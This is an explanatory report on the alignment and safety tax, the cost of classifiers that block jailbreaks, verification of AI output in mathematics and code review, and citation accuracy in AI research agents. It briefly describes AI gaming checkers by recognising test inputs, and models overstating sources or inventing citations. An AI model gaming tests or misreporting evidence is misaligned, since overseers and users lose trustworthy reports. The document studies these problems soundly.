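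A score of 50 means that the original model and the copy are equally helpful, so these percentages are not net losses. Gemma-3 scored about 18 in English and averaged about 37 in the other languages, so the judge preferred the original more often in both cases, possibly because removing the refusals slightly damaged the copy. The English copies of all four models scored between 0.6 and 2.5 points lower than the originals on ordinary tests of ability. Such damage would make the loss of helpfulness from safety look smaller than it is, but it doesn't explain the gap between languages.

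### Classifiers that guard a model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter around it. Anthropic does this with constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that read a conversation and block it if it appears to be about, for example, making a chemical weapon. They are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's own refusals. The classifiers are named after the "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects that Anthropic uses to generate their training examples.

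Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report that the first version of the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14 per cent without them.

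The best-known evidence that these classifiers work comes from an earlier prototype. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. The prototype refused far more requests than the later version, so it would be wrong to credit one system with both the prototype's results against human attackers and the later version's lower refusal rate.

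A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a design that needs much less compute. Their first improvement made the classifiers harder to fool by reading each answer together with the question, but it used 50 per cent more compute than the older system. They then split the work into two stages. In the final version, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity screens every conversation. This adds almost no compute, because the model produces that activity anyway. Only the most suspicious 5.5 per cent of traffic goes on to a full classifier.

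| System | Computing overhead, with the older system as 100 | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Reading question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, each with a separate classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the older system's overhead, not of the model's own computing. If the older system added about 24 per cent to the model's computing, the final version adds less than 1 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because the older system in this comparison was not identical to the one Sharma and colleagues measured.

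Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the earlier 0.38, which makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the older figure was a rise in refusals, measured on a different system. In their side-by-side comparison, the rate fell from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent, or from about one request in 1,400 to one in 2,000. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so false refusals must be rarer still. But when the researchers tested the screening calculation by itself, it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may get more than their share of the refusals that remain.

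The forum post about concentrating the safety tax proposed spending heavily on safety only where the risk is catastrophic. The two-stage design takes a similar approach, and it cut the overhead nearly 30-fold in about a year. Estimates of a safeguard's overhead can therefore go out of date as quickly as estimates of a model's capabilities. Other drawbacks may be harder to eliminate through engineering, such as any performance that developers give up to keep a model's reasoning readable for supervisors.

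### Young's geometric theory

The measurements don't explain why one model loses half its reasoning score and another loses nothing. Robin Young's *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (2026) offers a mathematical answer. A model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in another makes it more capable. Training can move the point only a limited distance, which Young calls the budget. How much capability the model loses as it becomes safer depends on the angle between the two directions.

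A walker on a flat plain is in the same position. Suppose she can walk one kilometre and wants to get as far north as possible, where north stands for safety and another direction stands for capability. Walking due north also takes her half a kilometre in the capability direction if that direction is 60 degrees from north, but half a kilometre the opposite way if it is 120 degrees from north.

Young's equation gives the best combinations of the two. If B is the budget, α the angle, ΔC the change in capability and ΔS the greatest safety gain possible with that change, then

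ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

With a budget of 1 and an angle α of 60 degrees, cos α is 0.5 and sin α is about 0.87. The largest possible safety gain is 1, which occurs when capability rises by 0.5 (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × √0.75 ≈ 0.25 + 0.75 = 1). At 120 degrees, cos α is −0.5, and the largest safety gain is still 1, but it occurs when capability falls by 0.5.

Young then defines a "tax rate", which for a single capability is cos² α. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the rate is 0.25 at both angles, even though safety training improves the capability at one and damages it at the other.

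| Angle between safety and capability | Capability change at the greatest safety gain | Greatest safety gain with capability held fixed | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The rate determines how much safety a developer can gain from a given budget while holding capability fixed, which is the budget times the square root of one minus the rate. But Young sometimes treats a high rate as meaning that safety greatly reduces capability. Although Young describes an angle of zero as an unavoidable trade-off, the equation gives a one-for-one trade-off at 180 degrees. At zero it gives ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together.

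The sign also matters for the two training methods. The second team removes all movement along the capability directions, which is like fixing capability in Young's equation. At 120 degrees, this avoids a capability loss of 0.5 but results in 13 per cent less safety. At 60 degrees, it results in the same reduction in safety and also prevents a gain in capability. The SAVeR² rule removes only harmful movement, so it would keep that gain.

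Young also predicts that part of the tax should shrink as models grow, because some of the overlap between safety and a capability comes only from superposition, the crowding of concepts inside a network. If 100 unrelated capabilities overlap with safety by chance, they add about 100/4,000, or 0.025, to the tax rate in a model with 4,000 dimensions, and a quarter of that in one with 16,000. But if the number of such capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, their contribution stays the same.

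The rest of the overlap comes from the tasks themselves, and making models larger won't remove it. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of readers as manipulation. Developers could test the prediction by measuring the loss on each task across different sizes of the same model family. The loss would be an engineering problem if it shrinks as the models get larger, but a real conflict between two things people want if it levels off.

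The theory depends on strong assumptions. It treats safety as one direction, or a few, and assumes these have been identified correctly. It applies only to small changes near the starting model, because larger ones may rotate the directions. It describes average behaviour, but defending against an attacker depends on the worst case. Its prediction about size assumes that networks pack unrelated concepts more or less at random. Young shows that the theory fits several earlier findings, including the losses in reasoning models, but says this isn't evidence for it because many other theories would fit them too.

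### Whether the tax can be negative

If aligning a model makes it better at its tasks, the alignment tax is negative. The simplest argument for a negative tax is that models without alignment training are awkward to use. A pretrained model continues a text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. According to Leike, people rating answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers significantly preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Most customers preferred InstructGPT too, and Leike thought they probably still would if OpenAI used a lot more computing power on the original.

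Critics can reply that this example is about following instructions, which hardly anyone regards as a burden. Leike himself notes that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may add a further tax. This fits Siddiqui and colleagues' conjecture that most of the tax comes from hard limits, not from teaching a model to do what people intend. The case for a negative tax is therefore much stronger for making a model do what users ask than for making it refuse.

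A second argument is that a model that reasons well can use that ability to recognise harmful requests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI, and credited their ability to reason and reflect. But those models differ from the others in many ways, including how much safety training their developers gave them. Huang and colleagues made a much closer comparison, before and after reasoning training, and found that the training more than tripled the share of harmful answers. Reasoning probably helps when a developer trains the model to apply it to safety, as the SAVeR² team did, and does little for safety otherwise.

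*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) takes the opposite position. It defines the safety tax as safety training that "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, and notes that a slight loss remained even with the methods designed to prevent it. This definition assumes that safety training always reduces performance, which researchers ought to measure instead. The SAVeR² paper has a milder version of the same problem, because its formula records any gain as a tax of zero rather than a negative tax.

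Two of the three smaller SAVeR² models improved on average, by 1.5 and 0.5 points. This is weak evidence for a negative tax, because the same training included maths and coding problems. When the researchers left those problems out, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse on both the maths test and the coding test reported. The gains may therefore have come from the maths and coding problems, while the safety training had no effect or even lowered the scores.

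A better baseline would be a model that had the same practice without the safety training. SAVeR² mathematically defines the tax of a single training step by comparing it with a step that trains only reasoning, but its main results compare the finished model with the one it started from. Under the stricter comparison, a model could improve during safety training and still show a tax, if it would have improved more without the safety part.

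## Verification: when checking adds capability and when it limits output

Refusals and filters can only hold back what a model would otherwise produce. Checking whether answers are right can also improve them, because developers can use the results to decide which answers to reward in training, and users can use them to pick a good answer out of many. But checking takes time, and when a model writes faster than people can read, human checking can limit how fast the work gets done.

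### Training with automatic checkers

Software can mark some kinds of work without human help. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with a stored solution, run a program through a set of tests, or check a formal proof line by line. To train a reasoning model with such a checker, a developer has the model make many attempts at each problem, marks them automatically, and adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to make the kinds of attempt that succeeded. DeepSeek trained R1 partly this way, on maths and coding problems.

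The finished model runs without the checker, which, like the baker's oven, helped produce it but isn't part of it.

If a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, all the marks are the same and the model learns nothing from them. Much useful work, such as a business plan or a letter to an angry customer, also cannot be marked reliably by software.

### Choosing among many attempts

A checker can also raise a model's success rate without any retraining. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20 per cent of its tries, and the tries are independent. The chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent, so at least one answer will be correct about 99 per cent of the time. A perfect checker would find that answer. A user without a checker could only pick one at random, and would be right 20 per cent of the time however many answers the model wrote.

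The model and the computing are the same in both cases, so the checker accounts for the whole difference between 20 and 99 per cent. This is a strong example in favour of the constitutive view. But as with pass@k, the gain depends on the tries being independent.

The gain also shrinks if the checker accepts some wrong answers. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. If each try has a 20 per cent chance of producing a correct answer, it has an 8 per cent chance of producing a wrong answer that the checker accepts. About 71 per cent of accepted answers are then correct (20 out of 28). More tries make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

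If p is the success rate per try and e is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is p / (p + (1 − p)e).

| Success rate per try | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

Harder problems require better checkers. This is a drawback because people mostly resort to many attempts when a problem is hard.

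A faulty checker can do more damage in training, because the model can learn which wrong answers get through. For example, a program can pass its tests by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that AI tools are especially prone to this, because they optimise for output that looks satisfactory and so tend to find any gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure.

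### Machine-checked proofs

Formal proof comes closest to perfect verification. In Lean, a computer language for mathematics, an author writes a proof in enough detail for a program to confirm that every step follows from the ones before. The reader then doesn't have to trust the author, which helps when the author is an AI model.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps for n choices, or about 10³⁰ steps for 100 choices. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this exponential growth in the worst case, and researchers had relied on it in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems are hard too.

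OpenAI's model found a method that avoids exponential running time, though it isn't fast enough to settle P versus NP. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found the proof on 16 October and OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. Anthropic announced its own refutation of the hypothesis the same day OpenAI did.

A Lean check establishes that the proof proves the formal statement. As Chip.pl's *30-letnia hipoteza do kosza* (2026) points out, somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the problem researchers meant, which is validation rather than verification. In this case, Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a somewhat weaker limit on the running time than the written paper, though still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.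 Deciding whether such a difference matters takes someone who understands the subject, but it takes much less time than checking the whole proof.

The checking program can also have faults. In September, the security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a short, bogus proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic had earlier announced a complete Lean proof of the theorem that was 13 million lines long. The bug isn't evidence against that proof, which anyone can run again on a corrected version of Lean. But nobody will read 13 million lines, so confidence in such a proof depends almost entirely on the checker.

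### A short counterexample and a long argument

Some results hardly need a special checker. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on social media that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, with Anthropic's model Fable 5. A polynomial map uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The conjecture is, roughly, that polynomials can also undo such a map if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space around a point, is the same non-zero number everywhere.

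The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is 216 characters long, and any mathematician can check it by hand, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. They only need to work out the determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place, since no inverse could send that place back to both. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* suggests that the hard part was finding a good way to search an enormous number of possible maps.

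OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, announced in May, took far more work to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than he thought possible. The claim covers an infinite family of arrangements, so it needs a proof and can't be confirmed by measuring distances. The model's proof relied on algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that first appears around page 39 of its record of reasoning. Nine mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, worked through the argument and rewrote it for other people to read.

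This human work did more than confirm the result. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used a newer model to write a complete Lean version, which made the result more certain but presumably no easier to understand. The Jacobian counterexample was quick to check, but Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia, told reporters that it reveals almost nothing. He contrasted it with the unit distance result, which took nine people to digest but which mathematicians could unpack and build on.

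### From a correct proof to accepted knowledge

Tao describes the route from an open problem to established mathematics as five stages:

1. Somebody generates a proof.
2. Somebody or something verifies it.
3. An author explains it so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, referee it and start to use it.
5. The result enters the textbooks, usually with a better proof than the original.

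AI has greatly sped up the first stage. Tao cites the First Proof project, which gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never been online. Expert referees accepted at least one solution for seven of the ten. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. He expects proofs to accumulate at each later stage, as some already have on a website that collects Erdős's problems. The site has dozens of AI-generated submissions, and no expert has yet volunteered to confirm the proofs in a substantial number of them.

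The same shortage can determine what researchers attempt. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes AI-guided work on Banach spaces, a kind of infinite-dimensional space. It reports that verification was one of the main bottlenecks, but generating proofs was not. Its examples all come from that field because there were practical limits on checking whether solutions in other fields were correct and important.

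Lean can reduce the backlog at the second stage, and AI has made Lean proofs much quicker to write, but this mostly moves the backlog to the third stage. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the interesting ones. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. Human authors who struggle with a step tend to leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show the reader where to slow down. He doubts that anyone can automate the fourth stage, since it consists of other people coming to accept and value the result.

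Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, is less sure that people will keep even the work of verification. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he says that AI now looks likely to do most of the solving while people verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

Whether the later stages are part of solving a problem depends on how the problem is specified. A Lean proof is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a statement is true, and the rest is overhead, but someone who wants mathematicians to be able to use the idea elsewhere also needs people to understand the proof.

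### The price of proving software correct

Engineers can also prove that software does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program on the machine may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed such a proof for its roughly 8,700 lines of C code.

Designing and writing the code took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, of which around nine went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Klein's team estimated that proving a similar system correct would take about six person-years. The proof took about nine times as much work as the code, and might take three times as much for a team that already had the tools. That much work could be reasonable for software that flies a helicopter, but few online shops would do it.

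AI has made formal proofs faster to write. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) quotes a post from June in which Tao said that AI was completing almost every formalisation task in one of his projects within hours. Only weeks earlier, expert volunteers had needed weeks for similar tasks. The seL4 proof ran to some 200,000 lines. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 65 times as long, although the two projects used different proof languages and length is a poor guide to difficulty.

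These examples are all from mathematics, and it is less clear how much AI has reduced the work of verifying software. A mathematician formalising a famous theorem already has its statement, whereas a software team has to work out what its system should do and specify it precisely. If Leveson is right that software accidents mostly come from wrong or incomplete requirements, making proofs easier will leave the main cause of accidents in place. Teams also change their software constantly, so they have to keep repairing the proof. AI may help a lot with that, since most repairs are routine and Lean or a similar program can check each one.

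### Reviewing code at a firm that doubled its output

Most software teams rely on a colleague's judgement instead of a proof. A developer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this check at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

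The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use of AI didn't change in the same month. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12 per cent, and it kept rising as developers used AI more. The main estimate is that a developer's output was 1.46 times as high at the level of use reached by April 2026. The raw figures rose further, partly because output was rising across the whole company.

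| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

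By rough arithmetic from these figures, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because their share went from 11 to 32 per cent of a much larger total. The company kept up by letting many pull requests go without human review. Requiring it for all of them would have severely limited output.

The company dropped much of its human review without visible harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. A defender of the cost view could conclude that much of the human review was unnecessary. But automated review replaced a lot of it, so the company changed who did the checking more than it gave up checking. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects nobody has noticed and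 code that will be hard to maintain. They take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a slow decline remains possible.

The remaining human reviews also took longer. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer than other changes of similar size to go from first human review to acceptance, but did not go through more rounds of revision.

The study covers one company, which did not limit spending on AI tools, and the developers chose when to start using them. He and colleagues therefore regard the gain as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

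### How much other AI-written code people review

Human review is patchy in open-source projects too. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review was more common in AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did.

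Even that gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests it came from a small number of very active people. The review rate for contributors the analysis calls "fleet operators" fell below 30 per cent. But their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

Developers have responded by using AI to help with review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand changes or guide their reviews, and between 13 and 23 per cent let it write review comments autonomously. This saves reading time, but developers then have to check the AI's output too. In the survey, 89 per cent said they checked whether the AI's comments on pull requests they were reviewing were valid.

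### From more code to more software

If checking limits output, gains in writing code should lead to smaller gains in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison developers were less likely to be using AI. To check the method, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

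With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for human work at the next stage. For illustration, if code and human effort carried equal weight at one stage, doubling the code alone would raise that stage's output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26 per cent.

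The largest drop, however, occurs before colleagues review the code. Developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines but changed only 3.9 times as many files, perhaps because AI writes longer code. Review by colleagues can explain at most the fall from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases, and decisions about what is worth releasing may also contribute to that fall. More releases didn't bring more users either, and faster checking wouldn't create demand for unwanted apps. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them.

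METR measured AI's effect on single tasks in a randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR timed each task in full, so the results reflect both the time spent checking the AI's code and the time saved by not writing it. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

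METR (2026) repeated the trial, starting in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals are consistent with no effect.

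METR considers the follow-up unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. Some ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. The slowdown in the first trial therefore no longer describes current tools, but it shows that working with an AI tool, including checking its output, can take more time than the tool saves.

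### Amazon's outages

Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in early March 2026, including one that locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) recounts a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon disputes this account, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code.

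The cause of most of the outages is therefore unsettled. In the one case Amazon accepts, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Reviewing the engineer's code might not have caught the problem, because the error was in the source of the advice.

The response is also disputed. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, describes reports that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, which Amazon denies. Its cloud division did tighten its checks after a separate incident in December 2025, when an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The division made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, according to The Stack.

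### When a checker pays for itself

The refund agent shows how the benefits and costs of checking combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent decides 97 per cent of requests correctly. Each correct decision is worth $5 to the shop, mostly in employees' time saved, and each error costs it $200 in wrong payments, complaints and lost customers. Without a checker, the average request gains the shop 0.97 × $5 = $4.85 and costs it 0.03 × $200 = $6.00, a net loss of $1.15.

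Now suppose the shop adds a checker that costs $0.50 per request, catches 90 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct decisions. Flagged requests go to an employee, whose time costs $5 per request, so the shop earns nothing on them. Correct decisions that the checker lets through bring in 0.97 × 0.98 × $5 = $4.75, and the errors it misses cost 0.03 × 0.10 × $200 = $0.60. After paying for the checker, the shop earns $3.65 per request.

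The general rule uses these letters:

- p is the share of requests the agent decides correctly.
- g is the gain from a correct decision.
- L is the loss from an error.
- d is the share of errors the checker catches.
- f is the share of correct decisions it wrongly flags.
- c is the cost of checking one request.

Without the checker, the shop earns pg − (1 − p)L per request. With it, the shop earns p(1 − f)g − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c. The second amount is larger than the first when

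(1 − p)dL > pfg + c.

The left side is the loss the checker prevents, and the right side is the gain lost when it flags correct decisions, plus its running cost. With the shop's numbers, the checker prevents $5.40 of losses per request and costs about $0.60.

| Agent's accuracy | Earnings per request, unchecked | Earnings per request, checked |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −$36.00 | −$0.58 |
| 90% | −$15.50 | $1.91 |
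| 97% | −$1.15 | $3.65 |
| 99% | $2.95 | $4.15 |
| 99.9% | $4.80 | $4.38 |

Without a checker, the refund agent must be right about 97.6 per cent of the time for the shop to break even, compared with 82.3 per cent with one. Between those two figures, the agent is profitable only with a checker, so the constitutive view describes the situation well. Above about 99.67 per cent, the checker costs more than it saves, and the cost view describes the situation better.

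The checker can be worth having even if it misses most errors. When the agent is 97 per cent accurate, the checker reduces the shop's losses if it catches more than about 10 per cent of errors, though it has to catch about 29 per cent for the shop to make a profit. But it may catch a smaller share as the agent improves, because the remaining errors are likely to be those that look most like correct decisions. If it caught only half of them, it would cost more than it saved once the agent was more than about 99.4 per cent accurate.

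The rule also assumes that an employee has time to review every flagged request. Out of 1,000 requests, the checker flags about 46, of which 27 are errors and 19 are correct. If the agent handles ten times as many requests, the employee gets about 464 flags and may start approving them without checking them properly, like the reviewers who approved pull requests without comment. d then effectively falls, even though the software still catches the same share of errors.

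L includes only the shop's own losses. If customers bore most of the damage and an error cost the shop less than about $22, the checker wouldn't pay for itself even at 97 per cent accuracy.

A shop may still need the checker after its agent improves, because it may trust the better agent with larger decisions. If the agent is 99.9 per cent accurate, the checker pays for itself once the average error costs more than about $667. The average could exceed that if the shop lets the agent handle refunds on laptops as well as kettles.

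## Provenance: what records of origin add and whom they serve

A record of origin lowers the cost of checking one request, which is part of the refund shop's rule for when a checker pays for itself. An employee who can open the order and the policy version the agent used may settle a complaint in two minutes, but without that record she has to reconstruct the case first.

But the person who pays for a record of origin isn't always the one whose time it saves. Citations in an AI's answer help the user decide whether to believe it, so good citations make a better product. A record of how a program was built mostly helps the program's owner after something has gone wrong. A label on an AI-made picture helps strangers who come across it later, but whoever posted the picture may not want them to know AI made it. If companies spend according to who benefits, citations should be the best of these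 records and media labels the worst.

### Citations in AI answers

An AI system that cites sources turns the user's question into search queries, opens some of the pages they return, writes an answer and attaches web addresses to particular claims. A citation is useful only if the page exists, is about the right subject and supports the claim. Anyone can check that the page exists by clicking the link, but checking that it supports the claim means reading it.

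Invented sources used to be common. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) revisited a 2023 test in which 55 per cent of ChatGPT's citations were fake, and found that recent models rarely fabricate citations, although some still do. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested older systems and found that 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed. When models could check their own links with an 83-line program, confirmed dead links fell to under 1 per cent, but the program couldn't classify 10 to 20 per cent of addresses, often because websites block automated visits.

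It is harder to check whether a cited page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, fetched the cited pages and used a language model to compare each claim with its source.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the subject | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
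| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More searching lowered the share of supported claims. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's limit from 2 to 150 tool calls, the share fell from 79 to 17 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 to 58 per cent.

The scoring is strict. A claim fails if the judging model's verdict is uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage counts as the source for every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may be sentences the citation was not meant to cover. Even so, if failures are independent, a reader who checks five random citations in a GPT-5.4 report has about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one that fails, compared with 73 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. A few minutes of checking will usually show that a report has errors, but will not locate the rest.

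Newer systems still overstate what their sources show. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) gathered evidence for and against each conclusion from the pages a report cited, and had a model judge whether the conclusion was stronger than the evidence. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6 materially overstated 23 to 32 per cent of their conclusions, depending on the set of questions, compared with 45 to 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited. The researchers think that reading more of them would help, but Luna overstated less than most of the others, so the share of cited pages a system reads can't be the main difference between systems.

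AI companies have mostly fixed the citation errors that a customer can spot with one click, but have made less progress on those she can find only by reading the source. So for companies to improve citations, customers have to notice the improvement as well as benefit from it.

### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers must cite the earlier decisions they rely on, and their opponents have good reason to look those decisions up. If an AI's citations serve its users, we would expect lawyers to check them carefully.

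On 9 April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case about Prince Global Holdings, a Cambodian conglomerate. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed earlier decisions and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026).

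Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) apologised in a letter to the judge and admitted that some of the errors were AI "hallucinations". The firm gives lawyers access to AI tools only after training them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Nobody followed the policy on this motion, and the firm's ordinary citation review also missed the errors, including some that people seem to have made without AI. The list of corrections runs to three pages and also covers several other documents.

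The firm could have used the citations to check the AI's work in private, but its opponents used them in court to check the firm's work. In a Louisiana case, a law clerk did catch invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined the lawyer $1,000.

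When the user skips the check, the other side has to pay for it, though courts sometimes order the user to reimburse them. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a court that ordered lawyers to pay their opponents just over $8,000 for responding to an offending brief and the proceedings that followed. In October a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

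The number of new court cases found to involve invented material is falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, whose database has 2,334 such cases. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He doesn't think the total is large, all things considered. But the database can include only errors that somebody caught, and the remaining ones may be harder to catch. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court that said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

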